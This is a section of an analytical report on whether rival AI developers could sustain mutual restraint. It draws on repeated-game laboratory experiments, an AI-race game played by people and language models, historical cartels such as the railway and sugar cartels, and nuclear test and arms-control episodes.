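Laboratory experiments give some evidence of which equilibrium people reach when restraint and racing are both possible. In a typical experiment, pairs of volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, usually with no mention of companies or states. Cooperating in these games corresponds to restraint, and defecting corresponds to racing.

### Making a game endless

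Experimenters can't run an infinite game in a laboratory, so they end the game at random, a method that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability that all players know, so nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Players earn the sum of their payoffs from every round. For a player who cares only about expected earnings, the probability of continuing acts as the discount factor δ.

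Participants know the experiment must stop some time that day, but *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the field, finds little sign that this matters. Cooperation always falls close to zero in the last round of fixed-length games, but it doesn't collapse towards the end of sessions with random endings. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compares the two designs directly and finds more cooperation in games with a random ending than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. Participants also estimated the length of the random games well. At a continuation probability of 3/4, which gives an average of four rounds, their average guess was 3.8.

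### Cooperation above and below the threshold

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied 266 students at New York University, who earned about $26 on average. The students played between 23 and 77 repeated games in a session and changed partners at random after each game. In every round, a player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. If both defected, each got 25. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version of the game. The chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played under one of the six combinations of cooperation reward and chance of another round.

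A player does better to play the grim trigger if the chance that their partner is playing it, rather than always defecting, is above the threshold in the fourth column of the table.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Patience threshold | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | None is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
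| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Only the top row falls below the patience threshold, and students there learned to defect. Cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to less than 6% in games that began after round 110. But being above the threshold was not enough to produce cooperation. In the second and third rows, most students defected even though cooperation was an equilibrium.

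The survey pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices, and finds the same pattern. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth repeated games.

| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the patience threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above the patience threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
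| Cooperation not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

### The risk of cooperating alone

The last two rows use an idea from the theory of coordination games. The patience threshold assumes that a player knows its rival is playing the grim trigger, but real players have to guess. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to play it or always defect. In this report's notation, the condition is

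δ ≥ (T − C + P − S)/(T − S).

In the pacing game, the risk-dominance threshold for cooperation is 0.6, compared with a patience threshold of 0.5. If a lone pacer lost 3 a round instead of getting 0, the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.75, but the patience threshold would stay at 0.5.

People respond to the risk of cooperating alone. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that people cooperated at different rates when only the payoff for cooperating while the other player defects was changed, though in standard theory that payoff doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium. In the pooled data, when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in games played only once.

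Risk dominance is still not enough for most people to cooperate. In one experiment, the continuation probability was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant at 0.8 or above, yet most players defected. The best predictor of cooperation is how confident a player needs to be that its rival will cooperate. In the first of the two tables above, cooperation rises almost steadily as the confidence needed falls, and exceeds 80% only where 16% confidence is enough.

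The table puts the pacing game on the same scale. For each level of confidence, it shows the δ at which that confidence is enough, the longest detection lag this δ allows at r = 0.6, and how often the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data cooperated when they needed the same confidence.

| Confidence needed in the rival | δ in the pacing game | Longest lag | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
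| 100% | 0.50 | 13.9 months | |
| 50% | 0.60 | 10.2 months | |
| 27% | 0.70 | 7.1 months | 61% |
| 16% | 0.78 | 4.9 months | 85% |

AI developers are unlikely to match the students' percentages, but the calculation suggests that a detection lag of 13.9 months, the longest at which restraint is possible in theory, is far too long for restraint to be likely. Developers would need to detect cheating in perhaps half that time.

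Confidence also depends on experience. In the pooled data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating, even though they were now probably facing someone else. They were also more likely to cooperate after an unusually long game.

### Noisy evidence in the laboratory

In these experiments, each player saw exactly what the other had chosen. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added noise by having the computer reverse each choice with a probability of 1/8 in most treatments. Players saw the resulting actions but not what the other had intended, so a defection could be an accident.

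Players still cooperated substantially more in treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium. In those treatments, the highest-earning strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate against a first defection. The survey estimates that lenient or forgiving strategies accounted for 47% of play without noise and 74% with it. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

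The finding is consistent with the earlier calculation that rivals with noisy evidence should use the mildest punishment that still deters. But a developer can exploit leniency. In the pacing game, one that knew its rival would tolerate any single breach could race every other round and average 4 instead of 3.

Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette (2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring in the same underlying game. With public monitoring, each player got a signal of the other's choice that was right 90% of the time, and both players saw both signals. By the seventh game, cooperation in the first round was slightly higher than under perfect monitoring, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only 134 people took part in these two treatments, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People still sustained cooperation with private monitoring.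 They used more complex and more lenient strategies under public and private monitoring than under perfect monitoring.

Lenient players avoid the problem that makes the grim trigger fail with private signals, because they don't have to treat one bad tip as a breach. The result doesn't confirm the complex equilibria that theorists built for private monitoring.

Noise does reduce cooperation in some experiments. In one that Aoyagi and Fréchette published in 2009, both players saw the same fluctuating signal, much like the market price in Green and Porter's model. Cooperation and average payoffs fell as the signal became noisier.

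Another experiment, by Matthew Embrey and colleagues, tested the theory of renegotiation. Players rarely chose a medium level of effort, which was the most they could sustain if they always renegotiated harsh punishments. The prospect of renegotiation may therefore limit cooperation less than the theory predicts, though players did use short punishments more often when the theory predicted them.

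### A race with a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han tested people in a game based on Han's evolutionary model. It is closer to an AI race than the usual laboratory game, which has no finish line and no way for a player to get ahead. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies.

In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

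Payoffs within a round were small. Each player got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 and the other 0.6. The expected earnings in a nine-round race show what the players faced:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
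| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the players do slightly better if both are unsafe, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, they do much better if both are safe, but a single unsafe move wins the whole prize at little risk if the rival has no time to respond. The maximum risk barely changes this temptation.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and willingness to gamble, measured with a choice between lotteries, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both treatments. They did so 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, a treatment the researchers added after seeing the first results.

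In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. A different regression, which allowed for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, roughly halved the estimated effect and left it just short of statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that were unsafe throughout, rather than from players responding to each other.

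The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development is weaker than the study's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this relationship was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, being further behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing unsafe development again.

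It is also hard to tell why players matched a rival's unsafe choice. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects after a defection may be punishing the other side. In this race, a player who falls half a step behind will lose the prize unless it catches up, so it has a reason to be unsafe even if it isn't trying to deter anyone. The experiment supports the idea that unsafe conduct spreads between rivals, but it doesn't show that the threat of a response led anyone to choose the safe option.

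### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves, 30 times each. The seven included several small, cheap models. Their average rates of unsafe choices over the first five rounds were very different:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
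| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and language models behaved differently even when their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This is the best policy for a player that expects its opponent to do the same, as a copy of itself probably would. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's choices.

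When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, language models' rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. Although the larger models may not have been confused, sensible-looking moves don't prove that a model understood the race, so these results are weak evidence of how a company advised by such a model would behave.

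### Talking to an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, and a fourth played against other people. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The payoffs were T = 37, C = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, so the grim trigger was worth playing only if a player was at least 27% confident that their partner was playing it too.

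| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 8 points lower than with the AI |

Restraint can be an equilibrium in this game even without communication, and talking helps each side believe that the other will choose it. Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos followed, found that when people played each other, a chat before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points and further chats during the game raised it again. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with an AI, the further chats added almost nothing, probably because the AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation to restore.

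When participants could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. Most partners never defected, so participants seldom had to act on these threats. Still, tacit restraint depends on such threats, and a rival that noticed they were often empty could cheat with less risk.

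### From students to companies

Experiments are best at showing cause and effect, because an experimenter can change only the chance of another round, or only the payoff for cooperating when the other player does not, and observe the result. Outside a laboratory, such conditions change together and rivals rarely reveal what they know. The direction of these effects is therefore more likely than their size to carry over to companies and states.

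Many players failed to cooperate even when cooperation was an equilibrium, although they knew the payoffs and the odds, faced a single partner, and in most games saw every move without error. AI developers therefore have little reason to rely on the patience threshold alone. But the players were strangers who usually couldn't talk, whereas the leaders of AI companies can make public statements and have long records of dealing with one another.

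The small stakes limit how well these results apply to AI developers. Losing a £2 prize matters little to a participant, while a company that slows down alone may lose its place in the industry. Since people cooperate less when they stand to lose more by cooperating alone, developers could be more reluctant than the students were to slow down first. On the other hand, none of these experiments included a shared disaster. In the AI race game, a setback hurt only the winner, so players' only reason to fear a rival's recklessness was that they might lose the prize. Fear of a common catastrophe could make real developers more willing to slow down together.

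Relying on students and online volunteers is less clearly a weakness. In repeated games where cooperation was an equilibrium, the survey found no reliable link between cooperation and gender, economic training, patience or attitudes to risk. Economists have also recorded discussions within teams playing these games and found strategies similar to those of individuals. But neither result covers an organisation in which investors, staff and a board want different things, or a government whose successor may abandon its policy.

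The games' short length is a more important limitation. Laboratory games end by chance and leave nobody with a lasting advantage, whereas an AI developer's decision to race may bring the end closer and decide who wins. Even the AI race game lasted only about nine rounds, and players who developed unsafely could not use a lead to move even faster.

The results also come mostly from people who had already played the same game many times. The survey estimates that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation by 61 percentage points in a player's fifteenth game, but by only 13 in the first. AI developers have experience of other markets, but they will play the contest over AGI once. Their first choices may therefore respond much less to the chance of future rounds than the theory predicts.

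## Evidence from cartels

Companies that fix prices face much the same problem as the players in these experiments, but with far more money at stake and rivals they know well. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or restricting output. Members have to enforce the agreement themselves because no court will. Cartels are now illegal in most rich countries, and where governments once allowed them, members generally assumed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable.

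Cartels are the largest body of field evidence on restraint between rivals who cannot rely on a contract. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys samples of between 23 and 1,348 cartels, along with detailed histories of 19 industries.

A firm that secretly undercuts its cartel partners gains sales only until they notice, and after a price war everyone can raise prices again and start from roughly the same position. An AI developer that races, by contrast, keeps most of the capability it has built. Cartels therefore resemble the easier case in the earlier calculations, in which a cheater's advantage ends when its rivals respond. However, AI developers might be helped to restrain themselves by fear of a shared disaster, which cartel members don't face.

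### A railway cartel and its price wars

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast belonged to a legal cartel of three to five members called the Joint Executive Committee. Its manager, Albert Fink, announced an official price and had people count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. The railways could therefore see how much grain each one carried, but not whether a rival was giving secret discounts.

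The official price collapsed several times. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether these collapses were failures of the cartel or the temporary punishments that Green and Porter's theory predicts. He had prices and tonnages for 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886. Ships on the Great Lakes offered a cheaper route until ice closed it each winter, which helped him separate changes in demand from changes in the railways' behaviour. He estimated one pricing rule for cooperative weeks and another for price wars, and used the data to determine which rule fitted each week better.

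Two rules explained the data far better than one. The average price was 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. The number of price-war weeks depends on the method. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) gives 125 weeks based on press reports at the time, 82 based on Porter's estimate, and 77 based on an 1893 Senate report on freight rates. By Porter's estimate, there were no price wars in 1880 or 1883, but they took up half of 1881 and half of 1885.

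Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested whether the price wars began after something that looked like cheating, as the theory predicts. He found that they came in unbroken stretches, as the theory requires. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, he put the number of price wars at between 8 and 11. Given Porter's total of 82 weeks, they lasted about 7 to 10 weeks each on average.

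Price wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total demand had been unexpectedly high. Both could be signs of secret discounts, but the statistical evidence was marginal. The threat of a price war also seems to have been too weak to deter cheating. According to Ellison, a railway that cheated could gain about 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. He also found that demand was suspiciously high for the official price in some periods, which suggests that some railways did give secret discounts.

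Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have reacted to evidence that the surviving data don't contain. With so few price wars, it is hard to tell which. Mariuzzo and Walsh found that unexpected movements in New York grain prices preceded the cartel's unstable periods, whereas unusual market shares did not. The railways therefore seem to have punished one another at least partly because of noise, as Green and Porter predicted. But some of the railways probably cheated, whereas in Green and Porter's theory nobody cheats in equilibrium.

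### How long cartels last and what ends them

In the samples that Levenstein and Suslow survey, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, but durations varied widely. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many collapsed within a year, but about twice as many lasted four to six years. In the industry histories, the median was six years and the mean was 14, because a few cartels survived for decades.

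The causes of failure differ greatly between samples:

| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitute products |
|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 26% |
| 29 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 59% | 41% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% |
| 50 cartel episodes in the industry histories | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | Just over 33% |

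The four samples of international cartels combine cheating with open disagreement, such as disputes over market shares, so they probably overstate cheating. The industry histories separate the two, and in them bargaining problems ended far more cartels than cheating did. Wars and legal action ended about another quarter of the cartels.

The low figure for cheating does not mean that members were rarely tempted, because members of successful cartels spent heavily on monitoring one another. In seven of the 19 industries, members sold their product through a joint agency, which left them little opportunity to cut prices in secret. Firms that could not monitor one another may never have formed a cartel that lasted long enough for anyone to study.

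Fear of punishment still mattered, as one episode in the bromine industry illustrates. The American company Dow had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. When the First World War stopped the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating, Dow began selling in those regions.

New entrants often broke up even determined cartels. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, sometimes with the help of state governments, but each arrangement collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter easily. The risk from entry also grows as a cartel ages, since outsiders have had longer to respond to high prices. In one sample, a cartel in its tenth year was 28–48% more likely to break up than one in its fifth.

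Fast growth may also make restraint harder to sustain. Growing stakes made restraint easier in the pacing game, but Japanese export cartels tended to end sooner when demand grew faster. A later study of international cartels found an effect in the same direction, though it was not statistically significant. Unpredictable demand did more harm to cartels than industry structure or the way members organised them.

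Experience helps firms sustain cartels. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, mostly without success, before forming a cartel in 1894. Their next cartel, founded in 1906 with a stronger industry association, lasted 50 years. AI developers would have to gain this experience during a contest that may end before they can try again.

### Rules and meetings in the sugar industry

Historians seldom have a record of what cartel members said to one another. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses one such record, more than 500 pages of notes by Louis Placé, an executive at a Philadelphia sugar refinery. The notes cover meetings of the Sugar Institute between January 1929 and mid-1930. Fourteen companies with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States had founded the Institute in December 1927. It operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices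 illegal in 1936.

The Institute never directly fixed prices or market shares. The refiners already announced prices publicly, and when one cut its price the others usually matched it within minutes, before customers bought. An open price cut therefore gained nothing, and only a secret discount could take business from a rival.

The Institute's rules made discounts harder to hide. A refiner could sell good sugar cheaply by calling it damaged, so members had to report every sale of damaged sugar. They also had to limit credit, enforce delivery dates and stop using brokers who ran warehouses, since a broker could pass on a discount by charging less for storage. Whenever the Institute closed one loophole, members found another, and the Institute had to write a new rule.

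One drawback of the rules was that the Institute refused to let large buyers in Buffalo receive sugar by barge, even at the higher railway rate, because barge deliveries made discounts easier to conceal. But the share of the price above variable cost more than doubled, reaching about three-quarters of its level in 1892, when one company had 92% of the market. Outsiders also benefited, as imports of refined sugar rose from less than 0.5% of American consumption to 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% by 1933.

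At the weekly meetings, members announced in advance actions that others might mistake for cheating, and an accused company could defend itself. In one case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner selling to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and concluded that it was only part of the refiner's bookkeeping. Under the grim trigger, or even Green and Porter's milder scheme, such an invoice might have started a price war.

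When companies actually cheated, their rivals usually ignored a single incident once the offender stopped. They matched open or persistent violations in kind. If one refiner lowered its railway rate to the barge rate, the others did the same, without also cutting prices or offering easier credit. Members threatened to abandon the rules only in the South, where cheating was widespread.

Genesove and Mullin point out that the refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model accept unnecessary price wars so that nobody ever cheats. The refiners' leniency resembles that of players in the noisy laboratory games.

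The refiners also had a practical reason for restraint. Their brokers earned a commission on every sale and were hard to switch back and forth between cooperation and a price war. A technology company that told its researchers to race for three months and then slow down again might have similar trouble.

Weekly talks did not weaken the threat of punishment, though theories of renegotiation suggest they might. The notes record no withdrawn threats and no company bargaining its way out of a punishment. This evidence comes from one cartel over 18 months, but it is unusually direct.

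### Reporting sales and paying for excess

Later cartels made reporting routine. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) models firms that cannot see one another's prices or sales. Under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the firms report their sales truthfully and then pay one another based on the reports. This fits the cartel agreements in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. The citric acid cartel of 1991–1995 worked much like the lysine cartel described earlier, with monthly sales figures and compulsory purchases from members that had sold less than their quota.

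Such a scheme suits a product like citric acid, which is easy to count and transfer. AI developers could report the computing power they use for training, but a company that has used too much cannot give back the resulting capability.

The vitamin cartels provide a rare test of whether the incentive to cooperate predicts when cooperation ends. Roche and 20 other manufacturers fixed the prices of 16 products, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2022) uses court records and market data to calculate whether a member gained more from keeping the agreement than from breaking it. For vitamin C, breaking the agreement was probably more profitable by the time the cartel collapsed in 1995. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, keeping it was clearly more profitable until prosecutors ended those cartels in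 1999.

In these markets, the strength of the incentive matched how long restraint lasted. Calculating that incentive required detailed data on costs, demand and the members' plans, which became available only because the authorities had caught the companies. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

### Agreements to hold back technology

Most cartels restrain prices or output, but two groups of carmakers faced accusations of restraining technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution.

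The complaint alleged that the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 model year before fitting a device outside California that stopped fumes escaping from the engine's crankcase, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. Outsiders broke this restraint, as they often do in price cartels. California approved devices made by independent companies, which triggered a requirement for the 1966 models, and the carmakers found that they could meet it with their own equipment.

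Los Angeles County officials, who had pressed the industry about smog for years, had asked the Justice Department to investigate. The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting guilt. They promised not to make such agreements and to license their existing pollution-control patents without charge. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided how much of the delay came from an agreement and how much from each company's own reluctance.

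The second case is better established, because the companies admitted their part. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded from June 2009 to October 2014. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They thereby avoided competing to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, even though they had the technology. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

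Both cases suggest that rivals with large research budgets can hold back a technology for years. But the temptation to defect was probably weak (T only slightly above C in the pacing game), because few buyers pay much extra for cleaner exhaust. An AI developer that moves ahead of its rivals, by contrast, may win both customers and investors. The carmakers also held back a safeguard, so the closest parallel in AI would be developers agreeing to do no more safety testing than regulators demand, which is nearly the opposite of pacing.

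### Caught cartels and silent ones

Many of the cartels in these samples are there because they were prosecuted. Levenstein and Suslow warn that undetected cartels may differ from detected ones. They might last longer because their members are more disciplined, or most might fall apart before anyone notices. Records of legal cartels avoid this bias but have others, because successful cartels leave more documents than failed attempts and scholars prefer to write about cartels with long or eventful histories.

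Prosecution also changes how cartels end. In 1993, the US Justice Department expanded a programme that offers amnesty to companies that confess, and prosecutions of international cartels surged. A member can now gain by reporting its partners, as Daimler did, as well as by undercutting them. Developers that secretly agreed to slow down could face the same risk, since competition law may apply to them too.

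A more serious limitation for AI is that nearly all of these companies talked to each other. Levenstein and Suslow deliberately study only explicit agreements, not tacit collusion. Members of those cartels met to choose among possible arrangements, settle disputes and adjust to new conditions. Difficulties with these tasks ended many of the cartels in the industry histories. The record is therefore good evidence that rivals can sustain restraint without a court to enforce it, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without meeting.

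Tacit collusion leaves little data to study, as Igami and Sugaya observe in a presentation of their work, so economists have to infer it from prices. One study of the American car market found that prices fitted tacit collusion in 1954 and 1956 but fitted ordinary competition better in 1955.

Steel is another example. From 1933 to 1935, a federal law let American steelmakers coordinate openly under an industry code. After the Supreme Court struck down the law, they apparently kept cooperating as they had learned to do under the code, with only brief and shallow bouts of competition when demand fell unexpectedly.

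## Evidence from arms restraint between states

Governments can openly agree to limit their arms because no competition law forbids it, and their archives eventually show what each side knew. No court enforces these agreements, so governments rely on each other's response to violations, much as cartel members do.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 without a treaty requiring it, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union fired two more tests in early November, but President Eisenhower did not resume American testing in response. In 1959, Time reported, he extended the American pause by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons. He later declared the United States free to test but promised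 to give notice first. In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned that any nation that broke the pause could expect others to be "forced to take the same road", which amounts to a trigger strategy.

Both sides lost little by pausing at first, because they had just finished large series of tests and had data to study. The temptation to resume testing grew as the data ran out. President Kennedy said in a televised address (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962) that the United States could learn nothing more from its 1958 results.

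Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests by the radioactive debris they scattered. An underground test produces mainly a tremor, and the tremor from a small test resembles an earthquake. American scientists also worked out that a bomb fired in a large cavity would shake the ground far less, a method called decoupling. In *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy said he knew of no way to verify underground explosions without inspections.

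The two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In March 1961 the Western powers offered to reduce the number from twenty to possibly twelve in each nuclear country, according to Menzies's *Statement by the Prime Minister*, an Australian government account. They also offered to extend a proposed moratorium on small underground tests from 27 months to three years. Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Some American officials feared that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, and the military wanted to resume testing. Kennedy kept to the pause, so suspicion alone did not lead the United States to punish the Soviet Union by resuming tests.

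France, the entrant, tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The moratorium lasted eighteen months after the first French test, probably because France was too far behind to threaten the others. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing, it cited the tests by France, an American ally, among its reasons. France also did not join the 1963 test ban treaty (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty*).

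### Two weeks or eight months to respond

On the evening of 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and the White House replied about two hours after the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union began testing on 1 September and conducted more than 40 tests in two months. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later.

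Large weapons required tests in the atmosphere, and the United States was not ready for those. Kennedy ordered preparations on 2 November, and the tests began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement. He said the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for "many months". If so, it would probably have needed about as long to respond to an American breach.

Kennedy had considered keeping American laboratories permanently ready to test but rejected the idea as unworkable, saying that leading scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never happen. A long pause can therefore lengthen the time a rival needs to respond to a breach. Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

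The eight-month lag probably doesn't explain the breakdown by itself, because it is within the pacing game's 13.9-month limit at r = 0.6, and the limit is much longer for governments that expect decades of rivalry. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin gave a simpler reason, that the pause preserved the United States' lead in weapons. If Soviet leaders preferred mutual testing to a mutual pause (P above C), the threat of American tests could not have restrained them. Khrushchev resumed testing even though he had predicted how others would respond.

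The United States and the Soviet Union both tested nuclear weapons heavily in 1962. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union refused all inspections. The United States began preparing larger underground tests the same month it signed.

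### Secret germs and visible silos

Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them without providing for inspections. Soviet leaders signed it and then expanded their programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

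The lag was about sixteen years, more than twice the 83 months that the pacing game allows at most, even at r = 0.1. The Soviet breach therefore fits the theory. American conduct does not fit a trigger strategy, however, because the United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned of the breach. Its leaders had given up these weapons before the treaty, partly because they saw little military use for them.

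*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares talks on freezing missile numbers in 1964, which failed, with the similar SALT I talks, which produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to satellites, which by the time of SALT I let each side count the other's launchers from space. Missile silos were easy to count because they are large, fixed and slow to build. Battleships were also easy to count between the world wars, since they took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary for counting them. The naval treaties held back construction of large warships until the mid-1930s, while competition in aircraft and land forces continued.

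A government that detects a breach still has to decide how to respond. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept complaining until the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. NIPP (2026), from an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington protects agreements by overlooking violations. Patience worked in this case, but the radar was unfinished and would have added little to Soviet strength for years.

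### When inspection reveals too much

Inspections can solve the problem of hidden weapons and cost little compared with an arms race, yet states rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

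In the pacing game, these requirements can conflict. Suppose δ is 0.6 and one state inspects the other. In each round that the inspected state races, inspectors have the same probability of catching it, and once they do, both states race forever. That probability must be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. Now suppose the inspectors' findings would give their own government an extra payoff in every round of a later race. That government will keep the deal only if the extra payoff is at most 0.67 a round.

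Suppose the inspecting state's extra payoff rises in proportion to the chance of catching a cheater. If perfect inspection would give that state an extra 0.8 a round, a deal works when inspectors catch between 67% and 83% of breaches. If it would give 1.2, security limits inspectors to catching at most 56%, which is below the 67% minimum. No level of access then satisfies both governments, even though each would earn 3 a round under the deal and 1 without it.

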